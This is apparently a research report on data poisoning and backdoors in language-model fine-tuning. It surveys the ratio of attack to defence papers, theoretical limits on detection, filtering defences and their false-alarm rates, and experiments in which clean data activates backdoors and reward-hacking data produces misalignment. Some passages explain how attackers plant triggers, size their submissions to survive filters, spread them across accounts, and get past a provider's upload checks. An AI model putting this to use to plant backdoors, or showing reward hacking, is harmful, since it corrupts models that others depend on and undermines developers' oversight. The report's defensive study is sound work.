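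More importantly for this report, none of the SoKs or surveys in Zhang's sample deals mainly with poisoning or backdoors. Four of the surveys concern large language models, and together they cite 156 attack papers and 86 defence papers, a ratio of 1.8. But these surveys mostly cover jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a finished model to break its rules, so the ratio may differ for research on poisoned fine-tuning data.

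### Where and when the papers appeared

The imbalance is much larger at security conferences than at AI conferences. In Zhang's SoK sample, security venues published 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers, or 2.1 to 1, while AI venues published 332 and 297, or 1.12 to 1. All four main security conferences published more attack papers than defence papers, from 1.95 to 1 at ACM CCS to 3.5 to 1 at USENIX Security. At four of the main machine-learning and AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), defence papers slightly outnumber attack papers. Computer vision is an exception within AI, with at least 4.6 attack papers for every defence paper at each of its three main conferences.

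Security conferences publish two or three attack papers for every defence paper, while NeurIPS and ICML publish slightly more defence papers than attack papers. Researchers could therefore get opposite impressions of the field depending on which venues they follow. Zhang takes the difference between venues as a sign that publication habits help create the imbalance.

In the same sample, the gap opened around 2016 and was widest in 2021. It seems to narrow after 2022, but Zhang warns against reading much into this. An SoK takes time to write and publish, so the bibliographies are missing papers from these later years, when most of the research on poisoned instruction tuning appeared.

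*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) provides a separate count for these years, covering only papers on backdoor defences at nine leading security and AI conferences. Abad and colleagues found seven papers in total from 2018 to 2020, then 15 in 2021, 24 in 2022, 51 in 2023 and 48 in 2024. The 2025 figure of 36 excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. The totals for the other eight conferences were 34 in 2023, 36 in 2024 and 36 in 2025, so growth had levelled off by the time Qiang and colleagues complained.

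Around 50 papers a year is a fair amount of research, but most of it has little to do with language models. Researchers tested more than 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of small images used to train simple classifiers. Nearly 60% of the defences act on a model that has already been trained, 33% act during training, and fewer than 5% act on the data or the set-up beforehand. A developer would have to catch a poisoned example before training to keep it out of the model altogether. Abad and colleagues did not count attack papers at the same conferences, so their figures show the trend in defence papers but not the ratio of attack papers to defence papers.

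### What the counts leave out

Sorting papers into attack and defence hides the defence work inside attack papers. Under Zhang's rules, the paper by Qiang and colleagues would almost certainly count as an attack paper, even though it proposes two defences. Attack papers on poisoning commonly include defence work. Of the 65 attack papers in the review by Fendley and colleagues, 35 deal with whether the attack persists despite defences, and 23 with whether it survives further fine-tuning. Some teams had to invent a defence because the standard ones did not apply to tasks such as writing code.

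Counting all of this as blue teaming would overstate the amount of defence research, though, because attack papers often test a defence to show that the attack gets past it. These papers most often tested ONION, a defence that removes words that make a sentence less fluent, and nearly all the attacks remained effective against it.

The review by Fendley and colleagues gives no ratio of attack to defence papers, because they collected only attack papers. It does suggest that the literature on instruction tuning was small. They found four papers on poisoning instruction tuning with concepts, such as a political slant or a writing style. *PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark for data poisoning, names four attacks on instruction tuning. Two of these are also in the review, so the two sources name six in all. Kim and Lee name two earlier defences for models that generate text. These counts give a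 ratio of three to one, but neither list of attacks is a full inventory of the field, and the two defences come from a short passage on related work. With numbers this small, a few overlooked papers could change the ratio considerably.

The academic record also leaves out unpublished work. Zhang suspects that this makes defence look scarcer than it is, because companies have good reasons to protect their models and few reasons to explain how. As an example, Zhang cites a systematization of knowledge (SoK) paper on the theft of models from phones and other devices, which reports no known industry defences against several of the threats it covers. There may be no such defences, or companies may keep them secret.

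It is also unclear how much effort large laboratories put into finding poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data for their own models, and there appears to be little public information about it. Amazon describes its checks on the Rufus-Air collection without mentioning a search for poisoned examples. OpenAI evidently checks the data that customers upload, since Bowen and colleagues had to get round those checks in 2024, but this doesn't show how thoroughly it checks the data for its own models.

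Even a perfect count would be a crude measure of effort or progress. One good defence can stop many attacks, so there is no reason to expect equal numbers of each, and Zhang does not ask for them. A young field may also need to learn how systems fail before it can protect them. Zhang finds this argument weak for topics such as membership inference (working out whether a particular example was in the training data), where the attacks have been familiar for years. The argument is more persuasive for instruction tuning, because the main poisoning attacks on it date only from 2023.

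### How far the 2024 claim still holds

"Notably inadequate" no longer accurately describes the amount of defence research. By May 2026, Li and colleagues could review defences for every stage of fine-tuning, although some aim to preserve a model's refusals rather than to stop backdoors.

The claim is better supported as a judgement of how well the defences work than as a count of papers. When Li and colleagues paired attacks with defences from different stages, they found that a defence designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. The results also depended on the model's architecture and on whether it had already undergone safety training. A developer who does not know how a model was attacked, or whether it was, cannot choose the matching defence, so the defences available in 2026 are still inadequate for that developer.

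## Why defence research lags

Defence research on poisoned fine-tuning lags for several reasons. The two with the best evidence are that showing a defence works requires proving more than showing an attack works, and that defenders usually have no examples of the trigger to work from. There is less evidence that academic publishing favours attacks. Well-known proofs show that some backdoors are undetectable, but they assume an attacker who controls the training or the finished model, and someone who only contributes data controls neither.

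### What each side has to prove

An attack paper needs only one case that works. Let $A$ be the set of attacks that a threat model allows, and $\mathcal{M}$ the models and datasets in question. The attack paper's claim is

$$\exists\, a \in A,\ \exists\, m \in \mathcal{M}:\ \text{ASR}_{\text{triggered}}(a,m) \ge \tau,$$

meaning that there exists an attack and a setting in which the success rate reaches some worrying level $\tau$. A paper proposing a defence $d$ has to show that

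$$\forall\, a \in A,\ \forall\, m \in \mathcal{M}:\ \text{ASR}_{\text{triggered}}(a,m,d) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ \Delta_{\text{clean}}(m,d) \le \eta.$$

A defence must keep the attack success rate below a small $\varepsilon$ for all attacks and settings, and keep the loss of clean accuracy below whatever $\eta$ the developer will accept. Zhang makes the same point, calling defensive claims implicitly universal and attack claims existential.

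One successful attack refutes the claim that a defence stops all attacks, so every broken defence can become another attack paper. Failing to reproduce an attack does not help defenders in the same way. When Li and colleagues could not reproduce the sentiment version of virtual prompt injection, the original result was still an example of the attack working, and their failure did not produce a defence.

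It is easier to prove that a defence stops every attack in a set when the set is small. Some defences train separate models on different parts of the data and let them vote, so that a few poisoned examples can corrupt only a few votes. This guarantees protection against every attack that uses no more than a certain number of poisoned examples. However, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that this number is very small and that such defences considerably reduce accuracy.

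Souly and colleagues think the defender has an advantage because the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. The defender therefore needs a method that beats the attack at hand, not every possible attack. But this helps only if the defender can work out what kind of attack it is, and publishing a defence removes the advantage, because later attackers can read about it and plan around it.

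### Whether academic incentives favour attacks

According to Zhang, researchers test attacks under favourable conditions and hold defences to a stricter standard. For example, gradient inversion attacks, which reconstruct private training data from a model's training updates, often work best when each update comes from a single example, whereas defences have to work in more realistic settings. Another example is membership inference, where the release of the GPT models led to a surge of attack papers, many with weak or flawed tests. Zhang also argues that each new model lets researchers publish an old attack on a new target, and that a defence against one threat can weaken protection against another, which gives reviewers more to object to.

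These examples show that weak attack papers get published, but showing that reviewers reject good defence papers would require data on submissions and decisions. None of the examples concerns poisoning, and AI conferences publish nearly equal numbers of attack and defence papers, which suggests that any bias varies between research communities.

Some work on poisoning fits Zhang's description. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares two attacks and lists defences, data checks and attackers with limited access as topics for future work. A paper on defences can hardly leave out attacks, because it needs them to test the defences.

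Defences often face easy tests. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports that researchers test many defences against poisoned examples chosen at random or by simple rules, which can drastically underestimate how vulnerable a model is. Choosing the examples more carefully took about 76 GPU-hours for one small benchmark, an amount of computing time that a motivated attacker could easily obtain.

There is good reason to keep the standard for defences strict, because an exaggerated defence may persuade a company to release a poisoned model. That is more dangerous than sending researchers after the wrong problem, as an exaggerated attack may do. If attacks are held to a lower standard, it would be safer to raise that standard than to relax the one for defences. For example, attack papers could be expected to report results at realistic poison rates and the settings in which the attack failed.

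Zhang makes broad proposals, including more public research on defences, more realistic tests, support for turning ideas into working systems, and better ways for companies to share what they learn. Zhang does not name specific interventions and calls the design of effective incentives an open question.

Zhang also considers the objection that the field needs better deployment rather than more papers, since many defences are costly, slow a system down or require changes to infrastructure. This objection is only partly convincing for poisoned fine-tuning, because Li and colleagues found no general defence in their tests that companies could adopt.

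### What the defender lacks, and what a defence costs

An attacker can use a few hundred prompts to test whether a backdoor works, while a developer who knows neither the trigger nor the intended behaviour has to search for both. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion two-token triggers, and a trigger can also be a topic, a writing style or the length of the input.

Defenders can narrow the search by comparing the suspect model with one known to be clean, but a suitable model may not exist. A company that downloads a fine-tuned model may have nothing to compare it with. A company that did its own fine-tuning still has the base model, but the fine-tuned model also differs from it in everything it learned from the unpoisoned examples.

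*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) presents UNMASK, a detector that needs no clean reference. Across 40 poisoned set-ups, it caught 99.3% of attacks on average at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 54.8% for the best defence adapted from other kinds of model. But UNMASK relies on a feature of models that write by filling in masked tokens, and most language models write from left to right. The set-ups also covered only two attacks.

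Defences can also require a lot of computation and discard harmless data. For each of their experiments, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small image classifiers on random subsets of the data to estimate how each training example affected the predictions. They then discarded the 10% of examples that looked most suspicious. In some experiments only 1.5% of the examples were poisoned, so at least 85% of the discarded examples were harmless. The defence worked well, in one case raising accuracy on images with the trigger from 20% to 85%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by between 1.6 and 3.3 percentage points across the experiments. Nobody could afford to train a large language model 100,000 times, and discarding 10% of the Rufus-Air collection would remove about 900,000 examples.

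High costs help explain why companies might not use a defence, but they explain the shortage of papers less well, since researchers can test ideas on small models.

### Telling a backdoor from an ordinary feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection. The trained model then tended to classify any picture with a hat as a cat. The altered pictures were fairly realistic and correctly labelled, so it is unclear why a detector should flag them.

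Some triggers arise without an attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the picture "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) gives further examples from models trained on clean data and argues that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts.

Every detector therefore has to assume something about the data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume:

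| Assumption | How the defence uses it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples look different inside the model | Removes outliers | The attacker makes them blend in |
| The trigger is small or has a certain shape | Searches for such patterns | The trigger is a natural object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean data | Removes examples that fit badly with the rest | The attack is clean-label |
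| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Trains models on separate parts of the data | Rare examples matter for accuracy |

Their own defence assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with a certain feature when the training set contains $k$ other examples with that feature. The output is a score that rises as the model becomes more confident in the label it was taught. The strength of the feature is

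$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k),$$

or how much one more example changes the result. A successful attack has to move the output a long way with few examples, so its strength must be high at some point. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the attacker's.

The assumption held in seven of eight experiments. In the eighth, there were so many poisoned examples that adding another made no difference, and training on smaller subsets solved the problem.

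Treating strong features as a sign of poisoning is less convincing for instruction tuning, where the data are full of strong features that developers want. A request for a translation, for example, should change the whole answer. Suppose a company's customer-service data include 100 examples recommending a product. They could have come from an attacker or from the company's own marketing department, and they might be identical in either case, differing only in whether the company intended them. A developer who writes down the intended behaviour can still look for departures from it, but no general-purpose detector can determine what the company intended.

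### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

Some backdoors are well defined but impossible to find in practice. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly plants a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details.

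In one version, the company adds a check for digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the normal decision. Since the bank cannot forge a signature, it cannot find an input on which the model misbehaves, however many queries it makes. An expert examining the model's internals might notice the check, but couldn't produce an input that activates it.

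The other version stays hidden even under a full inspection, but applies to simpler models in which the first layer of weights is random and training adjusts only the last. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, and cheats only when generating the random weights. These weights contain a hidden pattern, and adding a secret key to an input reverses the model's decision. Distinguishing them from properly generated weights would require solving problems that cryptographers believe to be intractable. The drawback for the attacker is that anyone who sees the same input with and without the key can work out the key.

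Goldwasser and colleagues also describe defences the bank could still use. It could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the company ran the training correctly. It could also average the model's decisions over slightly altered copies of each input, although this fails if the attacker makes larger changes than the bank expects.

Neither version is data poisoning, since the attacker controls the model or the randomness used to train it. The 2022 paper suggests that backdoors planted by poisoning would "likely fail to be undetectable". *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends this kind of result to pretrained models, but there the attacker edits the weights. These proofs matter much more to someone who downloads a model from a stranger than to a developer with suspicious training data.

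In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that poisoned labels alone cannot create the same protection. If an attacker's examples teach a model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the trigger rule too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker's model cannot learn it either.

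Kaneko tested this on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on one secret position, the attacker's models, trained on 10,000 trigger examples, distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85–93%. When the rule combined all 16 positions with secret weights, accuracy stayed at about 50% for both sides' models, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

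The proof assumes that the defender has a representative set of triggers, which a developer facing an unknown backdoor lacks. In one experiment, an existing search method found usable examples when the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings, but it mostly failed with ten. The proof also does not cover attackers who tailor both the prompts and the answers to a secret key. Within those limits, a poisoned backdoor is hard to find because the defender lacks information, and better ways of finding trigger examples could help defenders significantly.

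A defender might also wait for the trigger to appear. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a game in which the defender sees one input and must decide whether it activates a backdoor. The defender uses other inputs to predict what the model should output, then compares the prediction with the actual output. They prove that efficient detection is possible for any class of models that an algorithm can learn efficiently. They also prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, it is impossible for the much broader class of all programs of reasonable size, because the attacker can scramble the program. Here too, the attacker may alter the model directly.

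Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gets 15% of sums wrong. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$, has the program work out $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then has it add the results. Repeating this with different values of $u$ and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The paper's proofs cover tasks whose correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern. Nobody knows of such a pattern for open-ended writing, so the method does not yet help with chatbots.

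### Why language models are harder to defend

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that security problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than they were for simple classifiers. They list seven difficulties across six research areas, and only poisoning has all seven.

In older research on images, a typical attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. Researchers could therefore agree on whether a defence had worked, yet defending image classifiers remains a largely unsolved problem. Poisoning a chatbot to spread misinformation has no equally clear definition of success. Researchers often ask another language model to judge the answers, and the judge can be wrong. A model that refuses every request would look safe, so they also have to measure whether it is still useful. Training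 happens in several stages, and a later stage can erase poison from an earlier one or introduce new poison.

Rando and colleagues also point out that training a leading model from scratch can cost millions of dollars, which rules out careful experiments. This difficulty is less serious for supervised fine-tuning, which is far cheaper, at least for small models like those in the re-runs by Li and colleagues.

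Many of these problems affect attackers as well. For instance, Rando and colleagues note that nobody has a good account of what makes a poisoned example effective. Vague goals probably still favour attack research, because researchers can demonstrate an attack with one alarming answer, while a defence requires them to define everything it should prevent.

Rando and colleagues also argue that models may have improved on average while barely improving in the worst case. This is their reply to the more hopeful view that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones and that newer models are harder to attack. They recommend that researchers state in each paper whether they aim to expose a real weakness or to advance scientific understanding, and that papers of the scientific kind study narrow, well-defined problems. For example, researchers might claim that a defence against poisoning stops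 one specified behaviour when the attacker controls at most 100 examples, which would be a modest result but one that others could check.

### How real the threat is

If poisoning is rare, a shortage of defences may not matter much. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) argues that most studies assume an attacker with access to training data, which developers usually restrict for legal and safety reasons. *Ares* (2022) describes similar doubts among practitioners about attacks on machine learning, citing a survey in which most organisations had heard of inputs designed to fool a model but regarded such attacks as "futuristic".

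There seem to be no reliable figures on how often poisoning occurs. *Data poisoning*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI, states that none of the surveys and analyst reports the company checked gives such a figure.

Most of the incidents people cite are of a different kind. INSS (2026), an Israeli security think tank, mentions Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose behaviour users changed by talking to it in 2016. It also mentions manipulation of Wikipedia and of LAION, a huge collection of images from the web, which are both sources of pretraining data. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) estimates that poisoning 0.01% of one LAION dataset costs about $60, which shows that such an attack is cheap but not that a criminal has carried one out.

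Another common example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes research that found a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. It also reports that popular chatbots cite the network's sites. But a chatbot can cite a page it found through a web search, so these citations do not show that the propaganda got into its training data. None of these cases clearly involves poisoned fine-tuning data.

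The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that developers are safe, because a well-hidden backdoor could go unnoticed. That possibility is not evidence that hidden backdoors are common.

The argument about access is strongest for data that a company commissions and keeps to itself. It is weaker for open collections that anyone can contribute to, and does not apply to customers who upload their own data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* draws a related distinction between the models of large AI companies, which are hard to poison because the companies filter their data, and specialised systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often rely on narrower datasets with fewer checks. The article also describes a growing movement of activists who want to poison training data in protest, so some people evidently have a motive.

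The most widely reported experiment offers little evidence of practical harm. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, but it only made models produce gibberish (Fortune, 2025). They also acknowledge that they did not show an attack on pretraining data surviving realistic later training. Bowen and colleagues came closer to a real attack with their experiment on GPT-4o, but they carried it out as customers fine-tuning their own copy. As long as poisoning works in experiments but has no known victims, researchers can keep publishing attacks, while companies have little commercial reason to pay for defences.

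## Screening the data before training

Developers can try to filter out poisoned examples before training. Each kind of filter relies on a particular sign of poison, such as odd wording or an unusually high loss, and fails when the attacker avoids that sign. When poison is rare, even an accurate filter flags mostly clean examples. Experiments published in November 2026 show that a dataset that is almost harmless on its own can still create a backdoor once a developer combines it with clean data.

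### Deleting words one at a time

ONION, the defence that attack papers test most often, looks for words that do not fit their sentence. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, measured fit with perplexity, which is high when a language model gives a text a low probability. Let $p_0$ be the perplexity of the whole sentence and $p_i$ its perplexity without the $i$-th word. The suspicion score of that word is

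$$f_i = p_0 - p_i.$$

ONION scores each word by how much deleting it lowers the text's perplexity. In an invented example, if deleting a word lowers the perplexity from 400 to 150, the word scores 250. ONION then deletes every word that scores above a threshold, which the defender sets as low as possible without hurting accuracy on clean examples.

Qi and colleagues designed ONION mainly to clean the inputs of a finished model, but they also tried it on training data for a small model that judged film reviews. When the trigger was a rare word, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 13%. When the trigger was a whole sentence, the rate fell only to 97%, because ONION left some of the sentence's words in place and those words still worked as a trigger.

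ONION struggles to detect triggers that read naturally. Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* (2026) describes a clean-label attack that uses the wording of the task instruction as its trigger. Neither ONION nor three other defences stopped it on every dataset. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that some newer attacks had success rates near 100% even after ONION had cleaned the inputs.

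Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, also delete words one at a time, but they measure the effect on the model's answer instead of on fluency. They first train a small temporary model on part of the suspect data. For a word $w$ in an example $x$ with label $c$, they calculate

$$S(w,x,c) = f(x)[c] - f(x \setminus w)[c],$$

where $f(x)[c]$ is the temporary model's score for label $c$ and $x \setminus w$ is the example without the word. They average this over all examples that contain the word and have that label. SCOUT treats the words with the highest averages as possible triggers and removes every example with label $c$ that contains one. The developer then trains the real model on what is left. The extra work adds between 19% and 32% to the training time.

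The table shows attack success rates for one small classifier, MobileBERT, in the tests by Afane and colleagues.

| Trigger | No defence | ONION | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word in film reviews | 100% | 4.6% | 7.6% |
| Inserted sentence in film reviews | 100% | 17.7% | 0% |
| Biblical writing style in film reviews | 99.5% | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Ordinary medical word in lists of symptoms | 95.8% | 68.5% | 24.6% |

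SCOUT's advantage is clearest when the trigger is an ordinary medical word, which is fluent but has an outsized effect on the answer. It does much worse when the trigger is a writing style, probably because the style is spread across the whole text, so deleting one word changes little. ONION's 17.7% on the inserted sentence is far below the 97% that Qi and colleagues measured, so these results evidently depend a lot on the set-up.

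The defender must also tell SCOUT which label the attacker wants. With a classifier, the defender can try each label in turn, but a chatbot has no fixed list of answers. Afane and colleagues did test SCOUT against one chatbot attack, which steered patients to a particular clinic, on seven models with up to a billion parameters. SCOUT cut the attack's success rates from 31–100% to 0–52%. In all these experiments the attacker poisoned 5–10% of the data, which would mean at least 2,600 examples in a set of 52,000. A trigger word that appears in only 100 examples may be harder to detect.

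### Loss and gradients

A poisoned example often has an answer to which the model assigns low probability, so its loss tends to be high. Wan and colleagues used this to filter the training set for their sentiment attack. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model for two epochs on about 5,000 examples, including 100 dirty-label ones, then ranked all the examples by loss. Discarding the 6.3% with the highest loss removed half of the poison. Roughly one discarded example in six was poisoned, compared with one in fifty in the whole set. After retraining on the rest, the model still misclassified 35.2% of the triggered texts, and its accuracy on ordinary texts was 3% lower.

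The method depends heavily on when the defender measures the loss. After six epochs the model had also learned the poisoned examples, and removing half of the poisoned examples meant discarding 53.2% of the data, which is no better than deleting examples at random. When the loss was measured on a model that had not been fine-tuned, removing half meant discarding 22.4%. A defender who does not know which examples are poisoned has no direct way to tell the best time to measure. The test also used only dirty-label examples, and a poisoned example with a correct answer that the model already expects would have a low loss.

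Other filters use the gradient, which describes how training on an example would change each of the model's weights. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) computes a gradient for each example in the model's output layer and converts it into frequencies, similar to how image compression treats a picture. It then sorts the examples into clusters and discards the smaller one, on the assumption that a stealthy attacker poisons only a small part of the data. But the smaller cluster could be harmless examples that differ from the rest, such as the only ones in a certain language. If the dataset has no poison, this step removes only good examples.

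*GradSentry* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring each example separately. The gradient of a weight matrix is itself a matrix, and mathematicians can break it down into independent directions of different strengths. If $r_i$ is the share of the total strength in direction $i$, the spectral entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i r_i \log r_i.$$

With two directions, a 90–10 split gives an entropy of 0.33 and an even split gives 0.69. The method flags examples with high entropy because poisoned examples tend to spread their gradient more evenly than clean ones. This tendency is only empirical, so an attacker might be able to write poisoned examples with ordinary entropy. The defender also has to choose the threshold for flagging.

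### Review by a language model

A language model can also read the examples and flag anything suspicious. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1-mini read 1,000 examples, list worrying themes, and then remove every example that matched one. On a published backdoor dataset with an odd inserted word, it caught all the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 6% of the others, though some of those it flagged were objectionable for other reasons. It flagged 7.8% of the team's own clean data. A filter that needs much less compute, which compared word counts with those in a reference dataset, caught every poisoned example in the backdoor dataset with no false alarms.

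Natural-looking poison is much harder to catch. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies attackers who contribute examples to a shared dataset so that they can extract other people's private data from the finished model. A language model rated every prompt and answer on qualities such as relevance, safety and confidentiality, and three programs for spotting unusual text screened the same data. Most set-ups found no poisoned examples. The best one missed more than half of them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned examples caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.378 out of a possible 1.

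Draganov and colleagues found that none of eleven data-level defences consistently stopped their attack. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Tracing behaviour back to examples

A developer who has already seen a model misbehave may be able to find the training examples responsible. Data attribution methods estimate how much each example contributed to a given output. Roughly, an example gets a high score if training on it moves the weights in a direction that makes the output more likely.

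*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested this on models fine-tuned on 4,750 clean examples and 250 harmful ones. Given a prompt that had produced a harmful answer, its method identified the harmful training examples with nearly 100% precision. This is a strong result for harmful fine-tuning, but a developer facing a hidden backdoor would first have to find an input that contains the trigger.

*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) uses attribution to filter data before the final training run. The method needs a small set of unsafe outputs or training examples to compare the rest of the data with. In one test, a safety classifier selected the initial candidates, so the method would have trouble finding them if the classifier did not flag the attacker's behaviour as unsafe. In long answers, the many harmless words can also obscure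 the signal from the few harmful ones, and the method tries to reduce this noise.

Deleting an example with a high attribution score may not help. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimated influence of examples only weakly matched the effect of removing them or changing their weight in training. A developer should therefore retrain and retest the model before assuming that the deletion worked.

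### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a developer has 52,000 examples, 100 of which are poisoned. A filter catches 90% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. That false-alarm rate is slightly lower than those of the language-model reviewer above.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 2,595 | 49,305 | 51,900 |
| Total | 2,685 | 49,315 | 52,000 |

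Only 90 of the 2,685 flags are correct, or about 3%. At one minute per example, a person would need about 45 hours to check them all, and might grow careless after seeing about thirty harmless examples for every poisoned one. The developer could instead discard everything flagged, but that would remove 5% of the clean data and leave 10 poisoned examples in the set.

If an attack needs about 100 examples, 10 are probably too few and the filter has worked. But an attacker who expects the filter can submit more. To have $n$ examples survive a filter that catches a share $r$ of them, the attacker needs

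$$N = \frac{n}{1-r}.$$

For 100 poisoned examples to survive a filter that catches 90% of them, an attacker must submit 1,000. With the loss filter, which caught half, the attacker needs to submit only 200. Submitting 1,000 makes the attack harder to hide, since about 26% of the examples the filter flags would then be poisoned. Limiting how much each person can contribute would also help. Under OpenAI's cap of 200 prompts per customer for InstructGPT, the attacker would need at least five accounts to submit 1,000 examples.

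Ten remaining examples can still do harm. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that a security researcher needed only ten to make a model reliably write vulnerable code, in an experiment that cost less than $100. The clean-label attack described by Help Net Security worked with as few as six in some cases. The examples that get past a filter are likely to be the best disguised, so a second filter of the same kind may miss them too.

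Adding a second filter of a different kind can reduce the false alarms. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. If the developer removes only the examples that both filters flag, the number of clean examples lost falls from 2,595 to about 130, but the number of poisoned examples left rises from 10 to 19. Removing every example that either filter flags would leave only one poisoned example, but would also remove about 5,060 clean ones.

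False alarms are a bigger problem in larger datasets. In the Rufus-Air collection of 9.01 million examples, the original filter would flag about 450,000 clean examples and the same 90 poisoned ones, so only one flag in 5,000 would be correct. An attack can need about the same number of poisoned examples in a large dataset as in a small one, so a filter for large collections needs an extremely low false-alarm rate.

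### When clean data creates the backdoor

All these filters treat poison as a property of particular examples. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that an example's effect can depend on the clean data around it. In one experiment, they instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that all contained the same name. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists from the original model, written for prompts without the name, a copy fine-tuned on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the name and never when it did not.

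Longer training does not explain the result, because training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for the same number of steps still produced no German. When the researchers kept the total at 30,000 examples, the rate of German output was zero with no poison, 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned, and zero again when all of it was.

A more worrying experiment trained a model on examples of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the stated test for success without doing the task properly. The examples included a system prompt that openly asked for this behaviour. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When 80% of the training set was instead the original model's own answers to similar tasks under a normal system prompt, the rate rose to 15.7% under the reward-hacking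 prompt but stayed at 4.5% under the normal one. These rates may be somewhat inflated because each is the highest recorded during its training run, but this applies to both training sets.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a statistical method that fits the data while keeping its coefficients small. Their model has two features, the task (such as continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger. In the poisoned data the two always appear together, so either could account for the trait.

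An invented example shows how the method chooses between them. Let the task feature have size 10 and the trigger feature size 1, since the trigger is only a small part of the prompt. To fit the poisoned data, the coefficients must satisfy

$$10\,\beta_{\text{task}} + \beta_{\text{trigger}} = 1.$$

The smallest coefficients that do so are $\beta_{\text{task}} = 10/101$ and $\beta_{\text{trigger}} = 1/101$. The task then accounts for 99% of the trait and the trigger for 1%, so a conversation that contains the trigger but not the task will show almost none of the trait. Clean examples, which contain the task without the trait, add the condition $10\,\beta_{\text{task}} = 0$. The trigger then has to account for the whole trait, so $\beta_{\text{trigger}} = 1$ and the backdoor works in any conversation that contains the trigger.

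The full version gives the share of the trait that appears in a conversation with the trigger:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The preference for small coefficients has the same effect as adding some examples without the trait, $a$ of them with only the task and $c$ with only the trigger. With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the formula gives:

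| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Similarity $q$ | Share of trait $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.06 |

The last two rows broadly match the experiments. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instruction data brought the German rate to zero, and the model needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn the backdoor even with 100,000 clean ones. In the reward-hacking experiment, general instruction data still raised the misalignment rate to 9.7%, but mathematics problems had no effect.

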